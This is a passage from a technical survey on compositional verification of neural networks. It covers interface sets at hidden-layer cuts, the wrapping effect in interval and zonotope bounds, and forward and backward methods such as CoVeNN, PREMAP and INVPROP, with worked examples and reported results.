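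A tool can write the exact image of a prefix fairly compactly as a hybrid zonotope. Using that image as the interface set is much harder, because finding the range of even one neuron over it is a mixed-integer program. The binary variables represent the prefix's on/off choices, so the suffix proof may have to go through those cases again, and the cut would then save little work. Containment is also hard to check. Checking that a hybrid zonotope satisfies a list of inequalities takes one mixed-integer program per inequality, and checking that it contains another set is at least as hard as the same check for an ordinary zonotope.

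Zhang and Xu reduce the computation needed in two ways. They use the exact two-segment description only for neurons whose input interval extends a similar distance on both sides of zero, and the triangle for other unstable neurons. They also remove neurons that have little effect on the next layer, which they identify by checking whether the width of the neuron's interval times the sum of the absolute weights leaving it is below a threshold. They add an interval to the next layer's bias to cover everything the removed neurons could have contributed, so the result is still an over-approximation.

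They tested two digit classifiers on 1,000 images with darkened pixels and compared the results with α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes in bound propagation but doesn't use branch and bound. For the largest perturbation, the results were:

| Network | Proved robust, hybrid zonotopes | Proved robust, α-CROWN | Average time, hybrid zonotopes | Average time, α-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 69.2% | 67.9% | 1.75 s | 0.59 s |
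| Large | 68.8% | 66.7% | 3.60 s | 0.66 s |

For the two smaller perturbations, the methods were within 0.1 percentage points of each other and α-CROWN was again faster. The comparison doesn't show whether branch and bound could have closed the gap in the same time.

Zhang and Xu's largest network classifies small colour photographs and has four convolutional and two fully connected layers, the widest with 32,768 neurons. Removing neurons cut the total from 62,464 to 3,295 for the smaller perturbation and 3,812 for the larger. They describe this as a 90% reduction in each layer, but for the larger perturbation the last layer kept 269 of its 512 neurons. The whole computation took 3.19 seconds on average. They don't report how many images the method proved robust, so the test shows that it can run on a network of this size but not that its sets are tight enough to be useful. *Forward and Backward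 Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) extends hybrid zonotopes to recurrent networks.

### Which sets existing verifiers accept

The suffix verifier has to accept the interface set as its input condition, and for this reason the set is often a box. Liu and colleagues listed the input sets for 18 methods in 2020, of which fourteen took only boxes and four took polytopes. Three of the fourteen also needed all sides of the box to be equal.

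One reason is that the standard robustness problem, in which each pixel may change by at most ε, has a box as its input set. Boxes also make input splitting simple, because halving one side of a box gives two boxes. Verifiers already need an interval for each neuron to find out which ReLUs are unstable, so analyzing the prefix gives a box at the cut with almost no extra computation.

A verifier that accepts only boxes as input sets can still check the suffix on a zonotope, because a zonotope is an affine image of a cube. The user adds a linear layer in front of the suffix, with the generators as its weights and the centre as its bias. The multipliers become the new inputs, each in [−1, 1]. In the running example, the new suffix takes one input t, computes (1 + t, 1 − t) and adds the two values. A verifier that merges the two consecutive linear layers gets y = 2, but one that tracks intervals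 layer by layer gets [0, 4] again.

This doesn't help with the prefix triple. To refute that triple, a verifier must find an input whose activations violate at least one of the zonotope's facet inequalities, and there may be too many to list. If the tool has to check I against the prefix, a box or a short list of inequalities is easier.

A verifier that accepts only boxes as inputs can still handle a few inequalities if they are added to the suffix query. For example, to impose h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5 on the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], one can add a second output s = h1 + h2 to the suffix and ask for a point in the box with s ≥ 1.5 and y < 1. An exact solver returns "unsat" because s and y are equal here. Interval tracking alone bounds each separately by [0, 4] and returns "unknown".

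## Why does the error grow from cut to cut, and how fast?

An over-approximation at a cut contains activations that no allowed input produces. The next piece maps these extra activations forward along with the real ones, and the tool encloses the result in a new set, which usually adds more extra activations. This growth has three causes, which need different remedies.

### Three sources of error

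A tool that encloses a set in a simpler shape adds every point in the gap between the two. For example, if a layer rotates a square of activations by 45 degrees, the smallest box around the resulting diamond has twice the diamond's area. The error grows when the tool computes each enclosure from the previous one, which is called the wrapping effect.

A tool can also lose the information that several neurons depend on the same input, as it does when it puts a box around h1 and h2 in the running example.

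Relaxing an unstable ReLU adds outputs that the ReLU can't produce, and this happens in a monolithic proof too.

Wrapping and lost dependence are hard to tell apart with boxes, because a box can't represent any dependence between neurons. They are easier to distinguish with other shapes. Merging some of a zonotope's generators to save memory enlarges the set but keeps much of the dependence. The exact image of a prefix involves no wrapping, but it doesn't record which input produced each activation. This doesn't matter if the property concerns only the output, but it does if a later step combines the output with the input again.

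### Origins in dynamical systems

*Rigorously Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* (Kühn, 1998) reports that researchers first noticed the wrapping effect in the early 1960s, when interval methods appeared. Much of the early work concerned differential equations. *Interval analysis theory and applications* (2000) recounts that the first book on interval analysis, by Moore, grew out of a doctoral thesis on bounding their solutions. To bound a system's state after many time steps, one encloses the state after the first step, applies the next step to that enclosure, and repeats. A feed-forward network has the same structure, with layers in place of time steps.

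The enclosures can grow without limit even if the system settles down. *Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2023) gives the example of a filter that computes 1.8 times its last value minus 0.9 times the value before that, plus a small input term. Its true values settle around 14, but interval arithmetic gives a range of width 117 after 10 steps and about 10³³ after 100. The widths follow the same rule as the values, except that the minus sign becomes a plus, because subtracting an uncertain number adds to the uncertainty. This change makes the widths grow by a factor of about 2.2 per step, even though the effect of the starting values on the true values dies away.

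### Boxes and linear layers

The same calculation works for a network whose ReLUs are all on, so that every layer is linear. Suppose a box has centre c and radius r, where r lists half the width of each interval. Neuron i in the next layer computes a sum of the values z_j weighted by W_ij. Moving each z_j by at most r_j changes this sum by at most |W_i1|r_1 + |W_i2|r_2 + …, and the change is exactly this large at some corner of the box. The new radius is therefore |W|r, where |W| is W with every entry replaced by its absolute value.

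Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, compare two ways to continue through L layers:

- boxing after every layer gives the radius |W_L| … |W_1| r
- composing the layers first gives the radius |W_L … W_1| r, which is exact for each output.

Multiplying the matrices first lets positive and negative terms cancel. In the running example, the first layer has weights 1 and −1, and the second has weights 1 and 1. Boxing the activations between the layers gives y a radius of 1 + 1 = 2, so its interval is [0, 4]. Multiplying first gives a radius of |1 − 1| = 0, so y is exactly 2. For two layers, Mao and colleagues show that the two methods give the same result for every input box only if, for each input and output, no two paths between them have weight products of opposite sign.

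Now suppose the verifier cuts the network into K pieces and composes the layers within each piece exactly. If M_k is the product of the weight matrices in piece k, the final radius is |M_K| … |M_1| r. Using a box at a cut amounts to taking absolute values there, which prevents any cancellation across the cut.

This also shows how errors accumulate. Let e_k be the computed radius after piece k minus the exact one. Then

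e_k = |M_k| e_{k−1} + δ_k,

where δ_k is the new error that piece k would add even if the previous box were the tightest possible. Every later piece multiplies an error made at an early cut. If the absolute weights into each neuron of the composed pieces typically sum to more than 1, the error grows exponentially with the number of cuts. If they always sum to less than 1, old errors shrink.

### Twelve rotations

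The following network has twelve layers of two neurons each. Every layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees around the point c = (100, 100) by computing ReLU(Rz + b), where R is the rotation matrix and b = c − Rc. The input set is a square with centre c and radius 1. The values are large enough that every ReLU stays active, even in the loosest box below.

Every entry of R is ±1/√2, so |R| turns the radius (1, 1) into (√2, √2). Kühn uses the same rotation to show that boxes can grow by √2 per step. Twelve steps multiply the radius by (√2)¹² = 64. The twelve layers together rotate the square by 540 degrees, which maps it onto itself, so the exact radius is still 1.

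The result depends on where the tool draws its boxes:

| Boxes drawn after | Cuts | Final radius |
|---|---|---|
| every layer | 11 | 64 |
| every second layer | 5 | 1 |
| every third layer | 3 | 4 |
| layer 5 and the output | 1 | 2 |

Two layers rotate the square by 90 degrees, which gives another upright square, so the box fits exactly. Three layers rotate it by 135 degrees, which gives a diamond, so each of the four pieces widens the box by a factor of √2. The same is true of any piece with an odd number of layers. The error therefore depends on the position of the cuts as well as their number. Five cuts after even-numbered layers add no error, while a single cut after any odd-numbered layer doubles the radius. A tool can also try several sets of cuts and intersect the results.

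Wrapping can also force the verifier to treat neurons that are always on as unstable. If the centre is (10, 10) instead, the real activations never fall below 8.5. But if the verifier encloses the activations in a new box after every layer, the box's radius before the seventh ReLU is about 11.3, so the box extends below zero.

Revol describes a remedy for systems that apply the same matrix A at every step. It computes an enclosure only every k steps, with k large enough that |Aᵏ| shrinks boxes in the long run, and the enclosures then converge. Networks rarely repeat one matrix, so finding a good spacing for the cuts is harder.

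### Random and trained networks

With random weights, the number of cuts matters much more than their position. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) show in *Make Interval Bound Propagation great again* that boxing after a random orthogonal layer, which rotates or reflects n-dimensional space without stretching it, multiplies the radius by about √(2n/π), or about 8 for 100 neurons. Several independent random orthogonal layers in a row are equivalent to one such layer, so boxing after a piece multiplies the radius by about the same factor however many layers the piece contains. With ten layers of 100 neurons and a box after each, the final radius is about 8⁹ times too large, or roughly 130 million. With a single cut, it is about 8 times too large.

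Mao and colleagues define tightness as the exact radius divided by the layer-by-layer radius. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and 500 neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, so the box is about 18 times too wide. They also prove that, before training, tightness in such networks falls exponentially with depth.

The training method greatly changes these figures. Mao and colleagues measured tightness on a four-layer classifier of small colour photographs, in the limit of very small input boxes. No ReLU is unstable in that limit, so the measurement covers wrapping and lost dependence but not relaxation. Ordinary adversarial training, which uses deliberately perturbed images, gave a tightness of 0.001 and an accuracy of 81.2%. Training on the interval bounds themselves raised tightness to 0.803 but lowered accuracy to 63.0%.

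Single boxes therefore work much better as interface sets for networks trained to suit them. For other networks, a thousandfold overestimate in only four layers makes it unlikely that a box at every layer will be enough to prove a property. A tool that makes fewer cuts and analyzes each piece more precisely should overestimate less.

### A bound on the excess width

For networks with ReLUs, or with other activation functions that never decrease, there is a simple upper limit on the error from boxing at every layer. Xiang, Tran and colleagues (2020), in *Reachable Set Estimation for Neural Network Control Systems*, define the excess width as the width of the computed output box minus the width of the smallest box around the true outputs. The width of a box here means its longest side. They prove that

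excess width ≤ ξᴸ · ‖W_L‖ · … · ‖W_1‖ · (width of the input box).

ξ is an upper bound on the activation function's slope, and is 1 for ReLU. With this definition of width, ‖W‖ is the largest sum of absolute weights into any neuron in the layer. For the twelve rotations, each norm is √2, so the bound is 64 times the input width, which is close to the true excess of 63 times the input width.

But this bound is often far too pessimistic. The proof bounds the whole width of the computed box without subtracting the true width. In a network of ten one-neuron layers that each double a positive input, interval arithmetic is exact because there is nothing to cancel, but the bound allows an excess of 1,024 times the input width. Using norms also assumes that the worst neuron in each layer feeds the worst neuron in the next, and setting ξ to 1 treats every ReLU as on.

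The bound is more useful as a guide to reducing the error. It is proportional to the width of the input box, so smaller boxes tighten it. For a suffix, the input box is the interface set. Xiang and colleagues use this relationship to decide where to split the input. Their method runs the network on sample inputs, draws a box around the outputs, and splits only the input regions whose computed outputs extend beyond that box. On a network that predicts the position of a two-jointed robot arm, the method needed 397 regions and 0.14 seconds, while uniform splitting needed 16,384 regions and 4.4 seconds to reach the same output range.

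### What a cut loses compared with back-substitution

Bound propagation avoids much of this error inside a single network. DeepPoly and CROWN (the method that α,β-CROWN builds on) substitute backwards until only the inputs remain, and insert numerical ranges only then, after any terms that can cancel have done so.

A cut stops this substitution at the interface set. In the running example, the suffix proof can't replace h1 + h2 with (x + 1) + (1 − x), so it fails when the interface set is the box [0, 2] × [0, 2].

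The loss also affects later ReLUs. Suppose the suffix contains another neuron, ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1). Its input is always 1, which back-substitution to x confirms. Over the box, the input ranges from −1 to 3, so the verifier has to relax a ReLU that needed no relaxation.

A cut can also lead to a poor choice of relaxation in the prefix. In the widened example, with x in [−2, 2], the best slope for bounding the sum of the two neurons is 1. But the best slope for bounding h1 alone is 0, which gives h1 ≥ 0, while a slope of 1 gives only h1 ≥ −1. The slopes that give the tightest box are therefore the worst ones for the property. A monolithic verifier avoids this by tuning the slopes for the final property.

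The tool can recover what it lost at the cut if the prefix query computes a lower bound on h1 + h2 itself. Back-substitution then uses a slope of 1 and proves h1 + h2 ≥ 2, which is enough for the suffix proof. In a wide layer, it is hard to know which of the many possible sums to bound.

### A limit on layer-wise relaxations, even without cuts

Verifying the whole network at once doesn't remove the error from relaxing ReLUs. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) put earlier verifiers based on linear programming into one framework, in which each layer has its own convex relaxation. For ReLU networks, the best relaxation in this framework is the triangle that approximate star sets use. In the paper's experiments, even the best relaxation left loose bounds, a limit the paper called the convex relaxation barrier.

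For example, let x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], let h = ReLU(x1 + x2), and let the output be y = h − x1. The true maximum of y is 1. The input to the ReLU ranges over [−2, 2], so the triangle relaxation allows h to be as large as 1 + (x1 + x2)/2. At x1 = −1 and x2 = 1, this allows h = 1 and therefore y = 2, although the true values are h = 0 and y = 1. A verifier that uses only the triangle relaxation can't prove y ≤ 1.5, even though it works on the whole network at once.

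*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) got past the barrier by enclosing the weighted sum and the ReLU together, instead of the ReLU alone. In the example, this adds the inequalities h ≤ 1 + x1 and h ≤ 1 + x2, which are valid because both inputs lie between −1 and 1. The first gives y ≤ 1, which is exact. The method still handles one neuron at a time, but in experiments it proved substantially more properties than the triangle did.

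Other verifiers relax several neurons jointly or split neurons with branch and bound. MN-BAB, which Mao and colleagues used to certify their networks, does both. The barrier therefore limits a single pass with layer-wise relaxations but not the leading complete verifiers.

However, these methods can't repair an interface set that is too loose. If any point in that set leads to a bad output, the suffix triple is false, so even a more precise verifier can't prove it. The fix has to be made at the cut or before it.

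### Carrying dependence across a cut

One remedy is to pass on both the range of the hidden activations and a description of how they depend on the input. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) does this for neural networks that control physical systems. It represents each neuron with a Taylor model, a polynomial in the original input variables plus an interval, called the remainder, that covers the approximation error. The polynomial preserves dependence on the input, but the remainders form a box, so they are still subject to wrapping at every layer.

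To prevent this, POLAR-Express keeps the remainders symbolic. It stores the original box and the product of all the matrices applied so far, and computes an interval from them only at the end, rather than a new box after each linear map. For the twelve rotations, it would store the input square and the matrix R¹², which gives the exact radius of 1. Each layer also adds a new remainder from its activation functions, and the tool has to update the stored matrix for every earlier remainder, so the running time grows quadratically with the number of layers rather than linearly.

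Wang and colleagues also found that a smaller error at one layer can lead to a larger one after composition. They compared two polynomial approximations of the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped activation function. With a particular input model, the approximation with the smaller remainder produced a final remainder of about ±0.047, while the other produced ±0.025. The tightest enclosure at each layer is therefore not always the best choice, as the slopes in the widened example also showed.

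The POLAR-Express experiments show how much worse verification can get when only ranges are passed on. The baseline combined α,β-CROWN, which bounded the controller's output, with Flow\*, which bounded the physical system's motion. Across 30 verification problems, POLAR-Express reached a definite answer on all 30 and the baseline on 2. On a quadrotor problem, POLAR-Express proved safety in 13.1 seconds, while the baseline had not reached an answer after about three hours.

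This comparison probably overstates the effect for cuts inside one network. In a control loop, the controller's output acts on the same state that determined it, and the loop can run for up to 150 steps. In a network with two or three cuts, there are far fewer points where dependence can be lost. Symbolic information also makes the pieces less independent, because the suffix proof now involves the original input variables.

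A zonotope interface set represents dependence in a similar way, but the number of generators grows from piece to piece unless the tool merges some of them. Kühn's method merges them without making the error grow exponentially. It keeps the generators in m blocks, from small to large, and usually merges only small blocks into a box. It merges the largest block only occasionally, since the error from merging is proportional to the size of what is merged. If the system is stable and each step adds a bounded error, the overestimate after n steps is at most of order exp(c·n^(1/m)) for some constant c. Growth is exponential with a single block, and more blocks slow it down but require more storage. The theorem assumes a fixed number of dimensions, so it doesn't cover most networks directly, but a tool can apply the same principle at a cut by merging the shortest generators first.

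### Propagating only the boundary

Another way to reduce wrapping is to analyze less of the set. *Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses the fact that a homeomorphism, a continuous map with a continuous inverse, sends the boundary of a set to the boundary of its image. If the set of acceptable outputs has no holes and contains the image of the boundary, it also contains the image of the interior. The tool therefore only has to propagate the boundary, which it can divide into small pieces with less computation than the whole set.

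The first example is a network with two inputs, five hidden neurons and two outputs, with a square input set. Proving the property with interval arithmetic required dividing the boundary into 400 segments, or the whole square into 10,000 smaller squares. On a network with ten hidden layers of 100 neurons, the proof took 0.06 seconds with 20 boundary pieces, compared with 0.74 seconds and 64 pieces for the full set.

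The method also works between two cuts if the piece has the same number of values at both ends and is invertible on the interface set. Liang and colleagues check invertibility by using interval bounds to show that the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of partial derivatives, is never zero. A nonzero determinant guarantees only that the map is invertible near each point, but that is enough to ensure that interior points don't map to the boundary of the image. The test requires differentiable activation functions, so it excludes ReLU networks. A ReLU that is off also maps many inputs to the same output, so a piece containing one is often not invertible.

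If the map is invertible on only part of the set, the tool can skip the interior of that part. In one example, this reduced the number of small squares to analyze from 40,000 to 9,071.

The savings shrink as the layer gets wider. An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, so dividing each side into k parts gives 2n·kⁿ⁻¹ boundary pieces, compared with kⁿ for the whole box. With k = 100, the boundary has 25 times fewer pieces than the whole box in two dimensions, but in 50 dimensions it has just as many, which is far too many to compute. Set-boundary analysis therefore best suits narrow, smooth networks, whereas symbolic remainders and zonotopes also apply to ReLU layers of ordinary width.

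## How can a verifier compute the hidden-layer sets by itself?

A verifier can find an interface set by working forwards or backwards through the network. Working forwards, it computes a set containing all the activations the prefix can produce, then checks the suffix on that set. Working backwards, it starts from the output property, finds activations for which the suffix always gives an acceptable output, then checks that the prefix produces only those. CoVeNN works forwards and uses a box at each cut. Most backward methods come from research on describing the inputs of a whole network that lead to a given output. They also apply at a cut because the suffix is itself a network, with the hidden activations as its inputs.

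### The forward route in CoVeNN

As *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* describes it, CoVeNN cuts the network into K pieces by fixed rules and then computes a coarse box at each cut. An existing verifier bounds the outputs of the first piece over the allowed inputs, then bounds the outputs of the second piece over the resulting box, and so on to the end. If the final bounds satisfy the property, the proof is complete. Otherwise CoVeNN tries to tighten the boxes. For every piece except the last, it takes these steps:

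1. It searches for extreme activations. Gradient descent on the piece's input gives a low value L_sample for each output neuron, and a separate gradient ascent gives a high value U_sample.
2. It guesses a tighter box that lies between these values and the verified bounds, L_over and U_over:
   - L_int = L_sample − F(L_sample − L_over)
   - U_int = U_sample + F(U_over − U_sample)
3. It selects the P neurons with the widest guessed intervals and leaves the others alone.
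4. For each selected neuron Y, it asks the verifier to prove Y ≥ L_int and Y ≤ U_int. The verifier returns a proved lower bound l on Y − L_int, and another on U_int − Y.
5. It replaces the old lower bound with L_int + l and the old upper bound with U_int − l, using the l for that inequality.

If l is zero or more, the verifier has confirmed the guess. If l is negative, the last step loosens the guess by the amount the verifier could not prove. CoVeNN then verifies the last piece over the new box at the last cut. If that fails, it starts another round, up to four rounds in the published tests.

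The factor F lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the guess is the sampled box, which is very likely too small, and at 1 it is the old box, which gains nothing. Values of 1/3 and 1/2 gave almost the same results in the tests. The number of neurons per round, P, mattered more. Setting it to 128 worked better than 64, which tightened too little, or 256, which took too long.

### One round by hand

Suppose a cut passes two activations, n1 and n2. The coarse box is [−5, 5] × [−10, 10], and the samples range over [−2, 2] × [−4, 4]. With F = 0.5, the lower guess for n1 is −2 − 0.5(−2 + 5) = −3.5 and the lower guess for n2 is −4 − 0.5(−4 + 10) = −7. The upper guesses mirror them, so the candidate box is [−3.5, 3.5] × [−7, 7]. (The paper's own illustration gives [−3, 3] × [−5, 5], which does not follow from its formula.)

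If P is 2, the verifier has four inequalities to check. Suppose it returns these bounds:

| Inequality | Bound l | New verified bound |
|---|---|---|
| n1 ≥ −3.5 | −0.5 | n1 ≥ −4 |
| n1 ≤ 3.5 | 0 | n1 ≤ 3.5 |
| n2 ≥ −7 | −1 | n2 ≥ −8 |
| n2 ≤ 7 | −1 | n2 ≤ 8 |

The verifier confirmed only one of the four guesses, but the box's area still shrank from 200 to 120. If P were 1, CoVeNN would have worked only on n2, whose guessed interval is twice as wide, and n1 would have stayed in [−5, 5].

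If the suffix proof still fails and the samples stay the same, the next candidate is [−3, 2.75] × [−6, 6]. If the verifier confirmed every guess exactly, each round would multiply the gap between the sampled and verified bounds by F, so four rounds with F = 0.5 would reduce it to a sixteenth. The gap stops shrinking earlier if the samples missed the true extremes, because no verifier can prove a bound that a real activation violates.

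### Why guessing from samples is sound

Samples don't prove anything about the inputs between them, so CoVeNN uses a guess as an interface set only after the verifier has proved or loosened it. The guess cancels out of the result because proving Y − L_int ≥ l is the same as proving Y ≥ L_int + l. It is still useful because it gives the verifier a target at which to stop, and selecting P neurons directs the slower analysis to a small part of the layer.

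Every stored box in the chain always contains the image at its cut. The coarse boxes do because the verifier computed each one over the box before it. If all the boxes contain their images before CoVeNN changes a bound after piece k, they still do afterwards. This is because the verifier proved the new bound for every point in the box before piece k, and that box contains all the activations that really reach piece k. Shrinking a box doesn't invalidate later bounds, since a bound proved over a large box also holds over a smaller one inside it. So when the last piece passes its check, the check covers every real activation.

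This relies on the verifier being sound, but not on the quality of the samples. For later pieces, for instance, CoVeNN draws its samples from the previous box and may start from activations that no allowed input produces, but this only affects how good the guess is.

The method is limited because it describes the hidden-layer sets as boxes. In the running example, the coarse box is [0, 2] × [0, 2], and sampling at x = −1 and x = 1 finds the values 0 and 2 for both neurons. The sampled box and the verified box are identical, so interpolation cannot tighten the verified box. With this cut, CoVeNN would return "unknown" after any number of rounds.

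### Inner or outer?

The backward route needs the safe preimage. Computing a preimage exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, according to *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego and colleagues, 2025). Tools therefore compute an inner approximation, which contains only points of the preimage but may miss some, or an outer approximation, also called an over-approximation.

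Choosing the wrong direction makes a proof unsound. An outer approximation of the safe preimage can contain bad activations, so the suffix triple may be false for it. Each of the four possible sets supports a different conclusion:

| Set computed at the cut | What it shows about a real activation |
|---|---|
| inner approximation of the safe preimage | if inside, the output is acceptable |
| outer approximation of the unsafe preimage | if outside, the output is acceptable |
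| outer approximation of the safe preimage | if outside, the output is unacceptable |
| inner approximation of the unsafe preimage | if inside, the output is unacceptable |

The first two can provide an interface set. They are equivalent, because removing an outer approximation of the unsafe activations leaves an inner approximation of the safe ones. The last two can only refute a property, and doing so requires an actual input that produces the activation.

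The choice between inner and outer approximation also matters in other applications. Certifying that at least 90% of inputs satisfy a property requires an inner approximation of the inputs that satisfy it, because its volume is a lower bound on the volume of the full set. An outer approximation is needed to find every starting state from which a controller might hit an obstacle.

### Inner approximations from linear bounds

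*PREMAP* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses ordinary bound propagation to compute both inner and outer approximations of the set of activations that satisfy a property. Suppose the property is g(h) ≥ 0, where g combines the suffix with the output condition, and the verifier has found linear functions that bound g from below and above over some box of activations. Wherever the lower function is at least 0, so is g, so these points form an inner approximation. Wherever g is at least 0, so is the upper function, so the points where the upper function is at least 0 form an outer approximation. If the property has several conditions, each contributes one linear inequality to each approximation, and together with the box these inequalities define a polytope.

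This method is exact for the linear suffix of the running example. To see the effect of a ReLU, change the suffix to y = ReLU(h1 + h2 − 1) and the property to y ≥ 0.5. The safe preimage is now h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5. Over the box [0, 2] × [0, 2], the ReLU's input v = h1 + h2 − 1 ranges from −1 to 3, so y lies between λv and 3(v + 1)/4 for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line gives the outer approximation h1 + h2 ≥ 2/3. The inner approximation depends on the slope:

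- λ = 1 gives h1 + h2 ≥ 1.5, which is exact.
- λ = 0.5 gives h1 + h2 ≥ 2, which only just contains the image.
- λ = 0.25 gives h1 + h2 ≥ 3, which contains none of it.

All three satisfy the suffix triple, but only the first two can complete the proof. With the first, we must still show that ReLU(x + 1) + ReLU(1 − x) ≥ 1.5 on [−1, 1], which a bound-propagation verifier does immediately by substituting back to x. The backward route has therefore found a half-plane that works, although no single box does.

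If a monolithic verifier used the same slopes and the same ranges for the neurons, its back-substitution would reach the same linear function of h at the cut and then continue into the prefix. Using that function as the interface set stores the half-finished calculation, so the two pieces need not be in memory together. Unlike in the monolithic calculation, the suffix slopes are fixed before the prefix analysis begins.

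A single polytope is often too small, so PREMAP divides the region by splitting on inputs or neurons and computes a polytope for each part. It next works on the part where the approximation seems to miss the most volume. As in CoVeNN, samples guide these choices without affecting soundness. On a parking task with two inputs and two hidden layers of ten neurons, an exact method took more than 3,100 seconds for each of four preimages. PREMAP took 1.0 to 1.3 seconds to find inner approximations that covered 92% to 96% of the volume.

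But volume is a poor measure of success at a cut, because the real activations can occupy almost none of it. In the original running example, the safe part of the box [0, 2] × [0, 2] has an area of 3.5. An inner approximation could leave out only the strip where h1 + h2 lies between 1.95 and 2.05, cover 94% of the safe area, and contain no real activations. PREMAP2, the successor to PREMAP presented in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025), lets the user weight the samples. At a cut, one could give more weight to samples near activations that the prefix produces.

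PREMAP2 also extends the method to convolutional networks. One improvement is to pass the consequences of a split backwards as well as forwards. In the modified example, v < 0 means h1 + h2 < 1. Neither activation can be negative, so both must be below 1, and the box for that case shrinks to [0, 1] × [0, 1].

The number of dimensions is a larger obstacle. Björklund and colleagues split on neurons for this reason, but their image tests still varied at most a 6 × 6 pixel patch, or 108 colour values, while a hidden layer can pass on tens of thousands of activations. Using many polytopes also makes the prefix triple harder to check, because a counterexample must lie outside all of them and can violate a different inequality of each one.

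### Enclosing the unsafe activations

*Provably Bounding Neural Network Preimages* (Kotha, Brix and colleagues, 2023) introduced INVPROP, an algorithm that computes an outer approximation of the set of points h that lead to a given set of outputs. For each of several directions c, it finds a lower bound on c·h over all these points. Each bound defines a half-space that contains them, and intersecting the half-spaces gives a convex enclosure.

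The difficulty is that standard bound propagation can use constraints on the input but not on the output. INVPROP moves the output constraint into the quantity it is bounding, with a multiplier γ ≥ 0. In the modified example, suppose we want the largest possible s = h1 + h2 among activations with y ≤ 0.5. At any such activation, 0.5 − y is not negative, so

s ≤ s + γ(0.5 − y).

The maximum of the right-hand side over the whole box is therefore a valid bound. With γ = 0 the bound is 4, which adds no information. With γ = 1, replacing y with its linear lower bound s − 1 gives s + 0.5 − (s − 1) = 1.5, which is exact, so every activation with h1 + h2 > 1.5 is safe. INVPROP tunes γ and the slopes together by gradient ascent.

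Whether the proof succeeds depends on which directions the verifier bounds. Bounding h1 and h2 separately gives the box [0, 1.5] × [0, 1.5], which contains the real activation (1, 1), so this box alone doesn't complete the proof. Kotha and colleagues expect their method to work best with boxes when there are many dimensions, and to perform poorly with more complicated shapes.

INVPROP also uses the output constraint to tighten the ranges of the neurons inside the network, which makes the ReLU relaxations more precise. Because these ranges depend on later layers as well as earlier ones, it has to update them repeatedly. In one control problem, it enclosed the preimage of an obstacle, the set of states that lead to it in ten steps. The enclosure had 1.46 times the volume of the true preimage and took 18 seconds to compute. The previous method took 43 seconds and gave an enclosure about 4,000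 times too large.

The computation for this tightening grows with the square of the depth. Cutting a network into K equal pieces and tightening each separately would reduce that part of the work by a factor of about K. When Kotha and colleagues verified an object detector with 167,000 neurons, they instead limited the computation by tightening only the last two intermediate layers. Of 116 difficult queries, α,β-CROWN alone proved 48, and adding INVPROP on those two layers proved six more. This test is probably their closest to using INVPROP at a cut, because it tightens hidden activations, though the verifier still handled the network as a whole.

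### Passing boxes back and forth

A verifier can also alternate between the two directions. It assumes that a counterexample exists, works out which hidden activations could cause it and which inputs could produce those activations, and repeats. If no such activations or inputs remain, the property holds.

This proves the running example using only boxes. A violation of y ≥ 1 requires h1 + h2 < 1, and since neither activation is negative, all unsafe activations lie in the box where both are below 1. In the prefix, h1 < 1 means x < 0 and h2 < 1 means x > 0, so no input satisfies both. No box around the real activations could prove this property. The interface set is everything outside the unsafe box, "h1 ≥ 1 or h2 ≥ 1", which isn't convex.

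The modified example takes longer. Both activations must be at most 1.5, which restricts x to [−0.5, 0.5]. A forward pass over that range raises the lower bound on each activation to 0.5, so both must now be at most 1. This leaves only x = 0, where h1 + h2 = 2 and the output is acceptable.

*Out of the Shadows* (2025) uses the same idea with zonotopes inside branch and bound. The input and output sets share multipliers, so constraining the output to be unsafe also restricts the inputs. The method needed significantly fewer splits and was competitive with the top five tools in a recent verification competition.

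*BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) computes an inner and an outer approximation in one run by alternating forward bounding and backward contraction. The method is for networks with Bernstein polynomial activation functions, whose coefficients directly bound their range. It first narrows a neuron's output interval, then inverts the activation function to narrow the neuron's input, but only if the function is certain to be monotone over the current interval. Albool and Shoukry applied it to a polynomial imitation of part of TinyBERT, a small language model. The guarantees hold for the imitation, which has only been shown empirically to agree with the original.

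### Comparing the two routes

The forward route is simpler because it only has to produce a box, and CoVeNN has shown that this works at a cut on networks with up to 110 layers. The tests of PREMAP and INVPROP mainly cover inputs to whole networks, often with few dimensions, so there is much less evidence about how well their sets would work in a wide hidden layer.

However, the forward route does not use the property until the suffix check. CoVeNN tightens the widest intervals, even if the suffix hardly uses them. A neuron with an interval of width 100 and a single outgoing weight of 0.001 can change the next layer by only 0.1, while one with width 1 and weight 5 can change it by 5. CoVeNN would select the first neuron, but multiplying each width by the outgoing weights, as Zhang and Xu do when they remove neurons, would rank the second higher. A backward analysis includes these weights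 automatically and needs to distinguish activations only where the property depends on them, but each new property requires a new set.

The backward route also needs a forward pass, because linear bounds on the suffix require a bounded region of activations and are loose if that region is large. A coarse box from the forward pass is a natural starting region, and the backward analysis can then add the few inequalities needed to prove the property.

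Some methods avoid part of this work by giving up certainty or by changing the network. Marzari and colleagues use random forests to propose regions that satisfy the property, with statistical guarantees about how much of each region does. The suffix triple allows no exceptions, so these guarantees aren't enough, but a verifier could check the proposed regions, much as CoVeNN checks its guesses. Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, design a predictor for which the inputs with output at most g always form a finite union of ellipsoids. A suffix trained in this form would have an exactly known safe preimage for a property that bounds the output by g, leaving only the prefix triple to prove. This isn't an option for an ordinary network that is already trained.

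## Can hidden-layer specifications be learned from data and activation patterns?

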